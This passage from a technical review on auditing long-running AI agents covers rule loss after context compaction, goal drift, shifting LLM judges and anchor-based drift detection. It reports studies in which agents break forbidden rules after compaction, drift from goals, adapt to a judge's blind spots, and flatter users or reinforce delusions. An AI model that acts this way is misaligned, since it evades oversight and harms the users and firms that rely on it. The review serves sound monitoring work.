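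In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found much the same pattern in seven models. In each session, Chen stated a rule, such as a ban on e-mailing anyone outside the company, added harmless work, compacted the history, and then requested something the rule forbade. The models never broke a rule while the full history was in context. After one compaction, they did the forbidden thing in 30 per cent of sessions, compared with 47 per cent when they had never been given a rule. Across Chen's tests of compacted histories, the models broke none of the rules that survived in the summary and 38 per cent of those that did not. In a separate test with repeated compaction, the violation rate was 78 per cent after four rounds.

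Estimates of how often rules survive vary widely. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, took 20 sets of agent instructions from public software projects and compacted them with the prompt Claude Code uses. Salle and colleagues followed three anti-cheating rules through long programming tasks, and separately examined 269 instructions that users gave in real coding sessions.

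| Material | Conditions | Rules kept |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions added to long histories (Wang and colleagues) | One compaction at about 100,000 tokens or more | 17% on average |
| Existing requirements in coding tasks (Wang and colleagues) | One compaction at about 100,000 tokens | At most 28.6% |
| Real agent instructions (Zerhoudi and colleagues) | Text halved once | 53% |
| Real agent instructions (Zerhoudi and colleagues) | Text halved five times | 10% |
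| Anti-cheating rules (Salle and colleagues) | First compaction | About 69% |
| Anti-cheating rules (Salle and colleagues) | Tenth compaction | About 36% |
| Users' instructions in real sessions (Salle and colleagues) | Next compaction | 81% |

These figures are not directly comparable. Zerhoudi and colleagues checked whether the key words of each rule were still present, but did not observe in that test whether an agent obeyed the rule. The 10 per cent survival rate after five halvings partly reflects lack of room, since only about 3 per cent of the original text remained. A single compaction to a tenth of the original length kept 24 per cent of the rules. The 81 per cent in real sessions includes many descriptions of what to build, whereas instructions about what not to do or touch disappeared 37 per cent of the time.

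The model that writes the summary strongly affects how many rules are lost and how often agents break them. In Salle and colleagues' programming tasks, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked an average of 2.73 of the three rules, while those by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51, although both models were explicitly told to keep constraints that should persist. Chen gave agents summaries written by other models and found that violations depended more on the summariser than on the agent. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 per cent of sessions with its own summaries and in 53 per cent with summaries by DeepSeek-V4.

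Agents can also lose more instructions when the history is longer or the summary is shorter. In one set of histories, some of the methods that Wang and colleagues tested kept about 90 per cent of instructions at 10,000 tokens, but far fewer at 100,000. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88 to 23 per cent. Few real summaries are that short, so Chen's violation rates may be higher than a typical user would see.

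In Chen's experiment, compaction raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety rules, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, by only 6. Training had already taught the models to refuse many requests that would break the general rules. A firm that tests its assistant only with obviously dangerous requests could therefore conclude that compaction is harmless, even though its assistant no longer follows the approval rule.

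Compaction cannot explain every broken rule, because cheating began before the first compaction in Salle and colleagues' experiments. Ding and colleagues measured models' manner before and after compaction and found that it does not reliably undo changes in manner.

The most effective protection is to keep the rules outside the text that the software summarises. In Chen's tests, violations did not rise when the rule was in a system message, a set of standing instructions that the software preserves. Reinserting the rule word for word after each compaction also kept violations at zero in the main tests and added about 47 tokens. Wang and colleagues used a small model to collect rules as users gave them during a conversation. This preserved more than 90 per cent of the rules, and the agents then chose the compliant action in 93 to 96 per cent of tests.

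### Goal drift without an update

Agents can also drift from instructions that are still in their context. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues gave agents in a stock-trading simulation a goal and then exposed them to competing objectives. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent.

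*Inherited Goal Drift*, a 2026 follow-up by Menon, Saebo and colleagues, found that newer models were largely robust to drift in the same trading environment, but many drifted when they continued from the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted. This matters when a firm changes models, because the new model usually takes over the old one's history. Gamage (2026), which Chen cites, found that as a conversation grows longer, agents become less likely to obey prohibitions but keep following instructions to do something. This is another reason to test long sessions, even if the software has not compacted them and every rule is still in place.

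### Events that justify an immediate audit

Four kinds of event justify an audit without waiting for the next scheduled date.

| Event | What to check first |
|---|---|
| A rule change, by a person or by the agent | Cases just outside those that prompted the change |
| A new or revised tool | Its code and permissions, and how the agent uses it on risky material |
| A compaction | Whether every current rule is still in the context, and whether the agent obeys it |
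| A model update, including a new summarising model | The same snapshot and probes with the old and new models |

An agent that writes a lesson after every task would constantly set off the first of these. The firm can leave routine lessons for the scheduled audit and respond immediately to those that affect approval, payments or confidential information. It should test those lessons on difficult cases. For the April note, that meant testing an appointment change for a client in a dispute instead of a thirteenth ordinary change.

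A new tool needs an outside check because agents are poor at vetting tools. Shao and colleagues gave six models software projects containing hidden malicious code, and the best model refused only 7 per cent of them. An explicit instruction to assess safety raised that to only 69 per cent. An old tool should also be checked when an agent uses it on a new kind of data. One of their agents built a program to remove names and telephone numbers from customer records, then reused it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

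A full audit after every compaction would be impractical, because some of Salle and colleagues' agents compacted their context 15 to 28 times in one run. Software can instead compare each new summary with a list of current rules and restore any that are missing. An agent may still disobey a rule that is in the summary, so the firm should also test behaviour after the first compaction in real use, and again whenever the summarising prompt or the length of the summary changes.

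The evidence on model updates is less direct, because the misevolution experiments changed models through self-training, not through a provider replacing one model with another. Still, models differed widely in how they summarised rules, and newer models picked up drift from older histories, so it is risky to assume that a new model will treat the old notes the same way.

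## Experiments on auditors that change over time

When the accounting firm's audit score falls, the assistant may have become worse or the judge may have become stricter. A steady score is ambiguous too, because the judge may be missing violations that it used to catch. If *v* is the true violation rate, *d* the share of violations that the judge catches and *f* the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags, the audit measures

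*m* = *vd* + (1 − *v*)*f*.

The firm wants to know *v* but sees only *m*. The judge's error rates can change when somebody replaces its model or rewrites its prompt. They can also change while the judge stays the same, if the cases become harder or the firm changes its standard. The agent and the judge can also change together, which may leave the score unchanged.

### When somebody replaces the judge

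In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The proposals did not change, so any difference beyond random variation came from the judge. In the table, SD is the standard deviation of the scores.

| New version of the judge | Change in average score | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | Some reordering of the proposals |
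| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter, which could be chance | Much stricter on weak proposals, more lenient on strong ones |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 93% of proposals received the same score |

If a judge has only become more lenient, a firm can correct its scores by converting them to the old scale. That doesn't work for the new Gemma, because two proposals with the same old score can now need different corrections. The new Mistral's scores are useless for this task, but its comments don't reveal the problem, since it still described each proposal specifically and listed defects about as well as before. It also scored computer code without trouble, so a judge can fail on one kind of work and remain reliable on another.

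The firm also could not fix the problem by giving the new judge more background. When Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal, most of the difference remained.

One proposal is to test a new judge with about 200 calls before it scores anything that matters. If more than half the scores are identical, or the judge barely separates good items from flawed ones, the auditor should not use it. If the old and new judges' rankings differ more than either judge's own rankings do when it scores the items twice, the auditor should re-score the old material or keep the old judge. If the ranking holds but more than 10 per cent of items cross the pass mark, converting the scores may be enough.

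They set these thresholds after seeing most of their data, then tried them on two further pairs of models. The change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 met the test's criteria for conversion. On a larger set of proposals, conversion reduced the share that passed under one model and failed under the other from 33 to 19 per cent.

A newer judge may be no more accurate than the one it replaces. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive releases of the MiniMax model on four sets of human-labelled answers and found no reliable gain in accuracy in any of the nine comparisons.

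### Telling a changed judge from a changed product

Li tested a five-step method for deciding whether a fall in scores comes from a change in the judge or in the system it scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged streams of assistant answers like those in Li's sampling experiment, but this time both the judge and the assistant could change.

1. Before monitoring starts, set aside an anchor set of 200 answers.
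2. Have the judge score all the anchors, and record the average gap between its scores and the human ones. The gap need not be zero, because only later changes in it matter.
3. After every fifth new answer, have the current judge re-score one anchor chosen at random.
4. Run two alarms, both e-processes. The main alarm looks for a fall in the scores of new answers, and the anchor alarm looks for a change in the gap in either direction.
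5. If only the main alarm sounds, blame the system. If the anchor alarm sounds first, alone, or within a set waiting period after the main alarm, blame the judge.

The method works because a decline in the assistant cannot affect the anchors, whose text and human scores are fixed. When only the assistant had changed, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the judge in 2 of 60 runs. Li repeated everything on summaries of online posts without adjusting any settings.

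| Change to the judge | Anchors | Correct verdicts, assistant answers | Correct verdicts, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | 200 | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| New model version | 50 | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt, waiting period of 300 answers | 200 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Large artificial shift, waiting period of 50 answers | 200 | 120 of 120 | 114 of 120 |
| Large artificial shift, waiting period of 50 answers | 50 | 22 of 120 | 8 of 120 |

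The new version, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was slightly more lenient, by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the anchor alarm typically took about 500 answers to detect the change. The experiment tested only detection. The main alarm responds to falling scores, so a more lenient judge could not have set it off and caused the rule to attribute the change to the system.

The stricter prompt was a harder test because it lowered scores, as a decline in the assistant would. It instructed the same model to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when unsure. With a waiting period of 50 answers, the rule attributed the change to the judge in 91 of 120 runs on the assistant answers. Extending the wait to 300 answers raised this to 110 runs but delayed the verdict.

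In half of these runs, the assistant had also become worse. The rule still flags only the judge, because the main alarm is unreliable when the judge has changed. Li counts this as correct, but a firm that stopped there would miss the assistant's decline. The firm has to check the assistant again once it has a reliable judge.

The bottom row shows the effect of too few anchors. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring per 20 answers, the main alarm usually sounded about 300 answers before the anchor alarm. The monitor detected the change but attributed it to the system rather than the judge in 98 and 112 of the 120 runs. A firm acting on those verdicts might have rolled back an assistant that was working properly. Making the main alarm more sensitive causes the same error unless the anchors also detect changes sooner, because the main alarm then responds sooner to the judge's altered scores.

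The accounting firm can have the judge re-score all 200 anchors at the start of each audit instead of waiting for 500 letters to go by. At the prices Li used, this would cost about 31 cents. The main expense is the human scoring, since a partner who spends two minutes on each item needs nearly seven hours to score 200 anchors.

Li also ran two older kinds of detector on the anchor scores. The first, a common industry method, compares recent scores with the baseline after every new observation, using a 5 per cent significance test with no correction for repeated testing. It raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of the streams where nothing had changed, compared with 3 per cent for the e-process. The second, Page–Hinkley, is a relative of CUSUM. It had few false alarms after careful calibration, but on the assistant answers it detected the new model version only 8 per cent of the time.

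The anchor alarm can miss a change like the new Gemma's, which was stricter on weak work and more lenient on strong work, because the alarm tracks the average gap and the two shifts can nearly cancel out. The firm should therefore also compare scores separately for good and bad anchors, and check that the judge still uses most of its scale.

### A fixed judge and changing cases

A judge can also become less accurate without being changed, if the mix of violations changes. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of violations in routine letters and 50 per cent in fee disputes. If disputes account for 10 per cent of violations in January and 60 per cent in July, the judge's overall detection rate falls from 86 to 66 per cent.

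Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, studied this kind of drift using conversations between shoppers and a sales chatbot. People had rated the chatbot's turns from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation, and a judging model predicted the average rating. After some turns, another program used the human ratings so far to improve the judge's prompt. The researchers abruptly changed the mix of high and low ratings after item 214.

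The improved prompts lost much of their advantage immediately after the change. In one set of streams, a judge with a regularly rewritten scoring guide was typically 0.37 points from the human ratings before the change and 0.66 points afterwards, which was 12 per cent worse than the original, untuned prompt. After two more rounds of recalibration, it was 25 per cent better than the original prompt but still less accurate than before the change. The tuning may have fitted the judge too closely to the earlier cases, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

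Kleinkop and colleagues then compared two ways of deciding when to recalibrate. One followed a schedule with increasing intervals, and its next recalibration happened to fall 51 items after the change. The other recalibrated whenever the average error over recent items passed a limit.

| When the judge was recalibrated | Average error, rewritten scoring guide | Average error, evolved prompt |
|---|---|---|
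| On the schedule | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| When error over 20 items reached 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| When error over 50 items reached 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

The sensitive trigger did best, partly because it recalibrated more often. Its limit of 0.4 is close to the judge's ordinary error, so it would sometimes have gone off by chance. The comparison covers one benchmark and three samples of the stream, and it assumes that a correct human rating arrives immediately for every item. A firm with such ratings would have little need for a judge. If a partner instead rated only one letter in ten and the firm sent 20 letters a day, collecting 20 ratings would take ten working days.

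Recalibration also makes drift harder to measure, which the experiment does not account for, because a judge with a new prompt may score the same replies differently. In the anchor experiment, the stricter prompt changed scores more than the new model version did. The firm should therefore recalibrate between audits and re-score the previous audit's replies with the new prompt before comparing results.

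An improvement in the agent can also make a fixed judge less accurate. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to a mathematics problem. Judges trained on answers from older, weaker models did worse on answers from newer, stronger ones. This happened with every model and training method they tried. The judges were fairly small models trained specially for judging, so a general-purpose judge may lose less accuracy. Still, the firm should not assume that its old judge is as accurate after the assistant's June update as it was before.

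### When the agent and the judge change together

Suppose the assistant's true violation rate doubles from 4 to 8 per cent between January and July, while the judge's detection rate halves from 90 to 45 per cent. If the judge never flags an acceptable reply, the measured rate is 0.04 × 0.90 = 3.6 per cent in January and 0.08 × 0.45 = 3.6 per cent in July. More probes would make both measurements more precise but would not reveal that the violation rate had doubled.

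The two changes could have a common cause, such as one update to a model that both writes the letters and grades them. But the same figures can arise even if the judge has not changed. Suppose the assistant still commits the same kinds of violation as in January in 4 per cent of letters, and the judge still catches 90 per cent of them. In another 4 per cent of letters, the assistant starts committing a new kind of violation that the judge never catches, such as a politely worded promise that the firm cannot keep. The true rate is again 8 per cent, the overall detection rate 45 per cent and the measured rate 3.6 per cent.

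This second route is most likely when the agent learns from its scores. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes how an agent that adjusts its strategy after each verdict picks up the judge's preferences, such as a preference for long answers. *EPC* (2026) argues that calibrating the judge beforehand does not prevent this, because the agent adapts to whatever errors remain. The firm can reduce the risk by keeping audit scores out of the assistant's notes and using a different judge for any feedback the assistant receives.

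The firm's possible checks give different results in the two situations.

| Check | The judge has got worse | The new violations are of a kind the judge never catches |
|---|---|---|
| Measured violation rate, January and July | 3.6% and 3.6% | 3.6% and 3.6% |
| Known violations among January's anchors that July's judge catches | 45%, down from 90% | 90%, as before |
| January's letters, re-scored by July's judge | 1.8% | 3.6% |
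| Violations a person finds in 100 July letters that the judge passed | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 |

Anchors and re-scoring both reveal that a judge has become less accurate. When July's judge finds violations in 1.8 per cent of January's letters and 3.6 per cent of July's, the violation rate has clearly doubled. Neither check detects the new kind of violation, because January's material contains no examples of it. Only a person reading recent letters would find it.

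The anchors also need to include about 13 known violations to show a fall in the detection rate from 90 to 45 per cent, by the formula used earlier for probes. A random sample of 200 January letters would contain only about eight, so the firm should add more.

### Whether a constant judge's errors cancel

Kaplan argues that a drift audit needs a consistent judge more than a capable one. If the judge has the same blind spots and biases before and after a change, they cancel in the comparison. The equation for the measured rate shows how far this is true. With *d* and *f* constant, the difference between two audits is

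*m*₁ − *m*₀ = (*v*₁ − *v*₀)(*d* − *f*).

If the agent has not changed, a constant judge will find no difference on average, however poor it is. But if the agent has changed, the judge's errors shrink the measured difference. If a judge catches half of all violations and wrongly flags 10 per cent of acceptable replies, a rise from 4 to 8 per cent looks like a rise from 11.6 to 13.2. Detecting the change reliably then takes about 6,650 probes on each side, compared with 550 for a perfect judge.

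Kaplan acknowledges that the argument fails if the change lies entirely within the judge's blind spots, or if the agent recognises the test and behaves differently. The polite promises are an example of a blind spot. A judge's scale can also be too coarse. When Kaplan had a second model grade replies from 1 to 7, it gave the top grade to 97 per cent of those from a model trained on correct advice, so the scale could barely separate good replies from slightly better ones.

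A more common problem may be that the judge's error rates depend on the agent. A judge with the same model and prompt can still make more mistakes about July's replies than about January's. In the e-mail experiments by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, one unchanged judge's false-alarm rate was 12 percentage points higher for agents with memory than for those without, a gap that would by itself look like drift. Length could have a similar effect, because agents' answers tend to get longer in long sessions, and Yang and colleagues found that harmless padding still swayed the MiniMax judges in roughly 13 per cent of cases.

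Comparing a model with itself, as in Kaplan's null test, cannot reveal this problem, because both sets of replies have the same style and content. The firm can check for it by having a person score a sample of January's and July's replies without knowing which is which. If the judge's scores differ from the person's much more often on one set, the judge's errors do not cancel.

### What the remedies can and cannot do

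The simplest precaution is to use a program instead of a judging model wherever a program is enough. The firm can count unapproved messages from the mail log, and changing the judging model will not affect that count.

Where a firm needs a judge, it can *pin* one by requesting a fixed version by name. This prevents most unannounced changes, though Zhang and Yang caution that a dated version behind a provider's interface isn't guaranteed to have frozen parameters. Providers also retire pinned models. Hsu and Lu ran their agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google planned to retire on October 16, 2026, so anyone repeating the experiment after that date would need a different model. A firm that downloads an open model can keep it indefinitely. That model may be weaker than the best commercial ones, but this matters less for detecting change than for deciding whether a letter is good. Keeping the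 judge fixed doesn't protect the firm from changes in the cases.

Adding judges helps less than it seems to. Yang and colleagues found that when one model judged the same item several times, its errors had correlations of 0.66 to 0.97. By the usual formula for correlated votes, five such votes are equivalent to between 1.0 and 1.4 independent ones. Panels drawn from different model families also did worse than independent judges would have. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that models checking one another can remain consistent while moving away from human judgement, for example by preferring fluent answers to accurate ones.

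A judge from another model family is still useful as a warning device, since two providers are unlikely to update their models on the same day. If two judges that used to agree begin to differ, one of them has probably changed, or the agent has started doing something that they treat differently. It also makes sense to avoid a judge related to the agent. Hsu and Lu used language models to count the contradictions in an agent's instructions, but kept the counts out of their main results because these judges might have shared failings with the model that edited the instructions.

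Human re-scoring is the only one of these remedies that covers every row of the table above, and it needs fairly little reading. In January, a partner who reads 100 letters that the judge passed has a less than 1 per cent chance of finding three or more violations. In July the chance is about 84 per cent, whichever of the two explanations is right. People drift too, so the partner should also read a few of January's letters, undated and mixed in with the new ones. Where the standard is vague, the firm should use more than one reader. On one of Yang and colleagues' datasets, people agreed with one another slightly less than the best model agreed with them.

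When the firm has to change judges, the best response is to re-score old transcripts with the new judge. This puts January's and July's transcripts on the same scale without assuming that the new scale resembles the old one, which is why Kaplan recommends keeping every reply. In encouraging results from Singh and colleagues, judges trained on newer models' answers lost little accuracy on older models' answers, and sometimes gained. The firm should first check the new judge on the anchors, because a judge that gives nearly everything the same score will find no drift in any set of transcripts.

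### How anchors age and who may refresh them

Anchors become less useful as the standard changes. If the firm decides in September that routine appointment changes no longer need approval, some human scores in the anchor set become wrong. A judge that applies the new rule correctly will then set off the anchor alarm. Li notes that the alarm would still correctly indicate that the judge disagrees with the human scores, but would no longer be good evidence that the judge has changed.

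Anchors also become less representative as the work changes. Those from January, for example, contain few fee disputes. The Mistral judge failed on research proposals but not on code, which is a reason to test a judge on the work it currently does. Even anchors from the right field can misstate the difference between judges. The new Gemma seemed 0.30 SD stricter on a set of good and flawed proposals constructed as anchors, but only 0.11 SD stricter on the larger set of ordinary proposals. For GPT-5.5, the anchors understated the difference, giving 0.45 SD compared with 0.73 SD on the larger set.

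Finally, good agreement on the anchors proves very little if the firm has also used them to improve the judge's prompt, so Li keeps them out of all other calibration. Public material carries a similar risk because it may be in the judge's training data. The newer Qwen judge could identify 29 per cent of the research proposals and the older one 12 per cent, though Zhang and Yang point out that this doesn't prove the proposals were in the training data. A firm can avoid most of this problem by using its own letters and keeping them private.

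Li recommends periodic refreshes but doesn't say how to do them. The main danger is refreshing after the judge has drifted. The anchor alarm measures change from a recorded gap, so recalculating the gap at that point makes the drifted judge the new baseline. The firm should refresh only when the existing anchors show no change, or after it has investigated an alarm and decided which judge to keep.

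A cautious firm could replace a quarter of the anchors at a time. On the same day, the judge scores the old and new anchors, and people score the new ones and some old ones whose earlier scores they can't see. If the people's scores for the old anchors have changed, the human standard has drifted, and the firm has to settle that standard before it concludes that the judge has drifted. It should keep the retired anchors with their dates and scores so that a later auditor can repeat the comparison. Nobody has tested this procedure in a trial.

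The partner in charge of confidentiality should approve any refresh of the anchors and a colleague should countersign it, as with a change to the safety baseline. Neither the assistant nor the judging model should choose the anchors or supply their scores, because they would then contain the errors they are meant to expose.

### Auditors with memory of their own

An auditor could itself be a persistent agent, with notes on past audits, known faults and borderline decisions. These notes might help it recognise recurring problems, but they might also make it lenient towards a fault it has passed many times, much as a dozen approvals led the assistant to its April note. No known study has measured how an auditor's judgements change as it accumulates memory across audits.

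The closest evidence concerns what a judge is shown within a single evaluation. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) warns that a judge may rate the same response differently depending on which other examples it has been shown. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) finds that verdicts on multi-agent systems can depend on the other agents' answers shown to the judge, and recommends comparing verdicts with and without those answers. Memory would similarly expose a judge to old cases, but over months the effect could be larger, smaller or different in kind.

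Until somebody runs that experiment, it is safer to start the judge afresh for every reply and keep what it needs to know in a dated scoring guide that people maintain. A firm that wants an auditor with memory can test the auditor as it would test the assistant, by giving the same anchors to the auditor and to a copy without memory. If the auditor's scores change over successive audits while the copy's stay the same, the auditor's memory is probably responsible.

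## Deployed agents: case studies and the audit intervals in use

Experiments can show how an agent's memory goes wrong, but not how often this happens in everyday use or how many of these errors a routine audit finds. Two people who ran persistent agents for several weeks in 2026 have published detailed records. Other researchers have monitored commercial models from outside for unannounced changes. Regulators and companies have already chosen audit intervals despite the limited evidence.

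### A monthly audit of coding agents' files

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes six weeks in which three agent tools worked daily on one shared collection of files. The files covered job applications, language study and personal deadlines, and included the agents' own rules. Whenever an agent made a mistake that might recur, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a written rule or a program to prevent it. Once a month, a language model compared the documentation with the other files and their recorded history.

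"Drift" in this study means stale documentation, such as a page that gives the wrong number of files after someone adds one. These errors start in the stored state, but they may affect behaviour because the agents treat the pages as instructions.

The log contains 118 failures, of which 48 were stale documentation. Of these, 35 were found on 14 October, when Hassanzadeh Aliabadi ran two full audits. Without those 35, stale documentation accounts for only 13 of 83 failures. A firm that estimates its drift rate from its own log will have the same difficulty, because the log records when somebody found a stale note, not when the note became stale.

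This system can change a lot in a month. The rules grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then cut them by about a third, but they grew by 27 per cent over the next three weeks. Each new program check stopped one kind of stale statement, but a different kind appeared within one to nine days. The repairs also caused new problems. A timer meant to keep agents from editing outdated copies sometimes created conflicts while the agents were working.

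To measure how many errors the monthly audit finds, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi restored the files to their state just before a batch of corrections, which brought back 47 known errors, and then planted 20 more. Three Claude models each ran the audit three times.

| Model | Real errors found per run, on average | Range over three runs | Planted errors found per run, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 26.2% | 7–18 of 47 | 65.0% |
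| Sonnet 5.5 | 49.6% | 22–25 of 47 | 80.0% |
| Opus 5.5 | 41.1% | 16–21 of 47 | 83.3% |

The nine runs produced only eight false alarms in total, and at least 93 per cent of the findings in each run were correct. An error that such an audit reports is therefore probably real. A clean report is much weaker evidence that there are no errors, since even the best model missed half of the real ones.

That half may be an underestimate. An earlier audit by a language model had found 22 of the 47 errors, so the list favours errors that language models can detect. The nine runs also found nine genuine errors that were not on the list.

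### Why repeating the audit helped so little

If each Sonnet run had an independent 49.6 per cent chance of finding each error, three runs together would find 87 per cent (1 − 0.504³), or 41 of the 47 errors. They found 30, or 63.8 per cent. By the same calculation, all nine runs together should have missed fewer than one error, but they missed 12.

One reason is that some errors are harder to find than others. Together, the nine runs found 30 of the 37 errors that contradicted another current file, but just 2 of the 5 that were visible only in the files' history. Even unrelated auditors would tend to find the easy errors and miss the hard ones.

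The auditors were also similar to one another. They had the same instructions and tools, all three models came from Anthropic, and Opus delegated its reading to Haiku. The experiment included no auditor from another developer, so it can't show how much this similarity mattered.

The second and third Sonnet runs added about seven errors to the 23 that a single run found on average. Six runs by the other two models added only five more. Weekly audits would catch new easy-to-find errors sooner, but inspection theory supports shorter intervals as a remedy for missed drift only if the misses are independent, and most of these were not. The owner of these files would probably gain more by telling the auditor to check every page against the file history.

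### Why planted errors flatter the auditor

Every model found a larger share of the planted errors than of the real ones. Each planted error contradicted another document, the list of files or the file history, so that the experimenter could know it was wrong. Over the nine runs, the models found a wrong schedule in all 27 chances and a renamed item in 25 of 27, but a wrong description of what a program does in only 6 of 18 and an outdated deadline in only 3 of 9.

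Only 3 of the 20 planted errors were wrong descriptions or outdated deadlines. The models found 76 per cent of the planted errors overall, but would have found about 33 per cent if all 20 had been of these two kinds.

A firm that relies on planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain could badly underestimate them. Suppose its auditor finds 16 of 20 planted errors and 23 real ones. At a detection rate of 80 per cent, the firm would estimate about 29 real errors in total, with six still to find. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's files, an average Sonnet run missed at least 24 real errors. Opus did slightly better than Sonnet on planted errors, although Sonnet was better at finding real ones.

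Planted errors are still useful for rejecting a poor auditor. A firm should use its own past mistakes to estimate how much an audit misses, and it can preserve them by saving a snapshot before every correction. These should include mistakes people discovered by accident, because mistakes found by an earlier audit are the kind audits are good at finding.

The accounting firm's April note would have been one of the easier errors to catch. It said that appointment changes need no approval, which contradicts the instruction file, and the nine runs found an altered rule in 7 of 9 chances. A monthly audit would therefore have had a fair chance of catching the note in May, two months before the message to the client, if the auditor had read the assistant's notes as well as the instruction file.

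### Testing whether a rule is still needed

Written rules can also go out of date. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five past failures on Sonnet 5.5, using copies of the files from just before each repair and the same files with only the repair added. This resembles the comparison with a memory-free copy, but it removes a single rule or check instead of the whole memory.

The agent left a wrong file count in all three runs without the program that checks counts, and corrected the counts in both of the runs it completed with the program. Three other failures did not recur with or without their repairs, but two of those tests give little evidence about the repair. In one, both copies had a written ban on the same mistake, and in the other, the agent never attempted the command that the repair blocks. The third repair is a written rule that the newer model may no longer need. Sonnet declined the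 fifth task every time.

Three clean runs are weak evidence for deleting it. A failure that occurs 63 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of not appearing in three runs. With sixty runs, the same is true of a failure that occurs about 5 per cent of the time. The 30 replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so sixty would cost roughly $7.

The replays also exposed a problem with testing old snapshots. The copies contained old deadlines, but the software read the current date from the computer. This made the deadlines look urgent, so the agent applied a rule against side projects and declined 7 of the 30 tasks. A firm that tests a January snapshot in July should set the copy's clock to January.

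### Springdrift's 23 days

Brady ran the Springdrift system for 23 days in March 2026, with one agent and one operator. The agent worked on 19 of those days, made 3,797 tool calls and produced 24,035 activity log entries. Its records took up about 41 megabytes in total, so operators do not need to discard such logs after a few weeks to save space.

Brady shows that an auditor can reconstruct an agent's step from saved files, without the running system. In the example, from 28 March, the log shows that the safety check accepted the input, and that the software classed the request as complex and sent it to Claude Opus 4.6. Over the next 56 seconds the agent called the model six times and made five tool calls, two of which wrote to its memory. With similar logs, the accounting firm could find out which notes the assistant had in its context when it wrote the July message. The firm would still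 have to test copies of the assistant to learn which of those notes affected the message.

Complete logs can also be wrong. In one episode, the agent noticed that its overall statistics didn't match the records of individual steps, and traced this to a logging fault. In a more serious case, a tool that let helper agents put questions to the operator passed their text to the main agent as if the operator had typed it, and the log recorded it as ordinary user input. The agent noticed odd patterns in the conversation, and Brady confirmed the fault and replaced the tool. An auditor who trusted the labels would have mistaken the helper agents' text for instructions from the operator. Likewise, an entry such as "approved by the manager" is good evidence only if the assistant cannot create it.

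These episodes show what is possible but don't establish how often it happens. Brady chose five of them from 98 log entries that matched a keyword search, and did not check how often the agent misdiagnosed its own faults. Brady also describes the reconstructed step of 28 March as the diagnosis of the logging fault, but elsewhere dates that diagnosis to 15 March. Springdrift includes a drift detector, which Brady did not evaluate. A stable baseline would have been hard to find anyway, because Brady used seven models and adjusted the safety thresholds during the deployment.

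The deployment was also too short to help much with choosing an audit interval. If drift began once every 100 days on average, a single agent would have a 79 per cent chance of going 23 days without any. Some changes in Springdrift's memory are designed to take longer than 23 days. At the default settings, confidence in a stored fact halves every 30 days, and the fast index of past events covers 30 days. Brady's agent did not run long enough for its oldest memories to drop out of the index.

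### Changes behind an unchanged model name

An operator can log everything an agent does and still not know that the provider has changed the model. The best-known early evidence is a 2023 comparison by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, who tested two releases each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, several months apart. Performance improved on some tasks and worsened on others, according to the summary in *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI has since replaced both models, but the comparison prompted much of the later work on monitoring.

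*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found a larger change in the version of GPT-5 used for ChatGPT. Another model played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, pseudo-science or manic ideas, and talked to GPT-5 for 20 turns from each of 14 opening messages. A grading model counted harmful behaviours, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. Harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one in August 2025, but helpful ones were well ahead in October.

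The August conversations came from a separate project, SpiralBench, so a difference in procedure might explain some of the reversal. But GPT-4o scored about the same in both months on the same messages, which makes that explanation less likely. OpenAI also documents the model name "gpt-5-chat-latest" as pointing to whichever version ChatGPT currently uses, so users could expect the model behind it to change.

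A model's behavior can also depend on how it is accessed. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o suggested outside help about 40 times as often on ChatGPT's website as through the API, the interface that other programs use. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that, over three months, the web version of a Grok model went from endorsing a pseudo-scientific claim to scoring it 0 in 13 of 15 runs, while the API version, under the same model name, kept scoring it about 75. A firm should therefore send its probes through the same route that its agent uses.

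### Fingerprinting a model from outside

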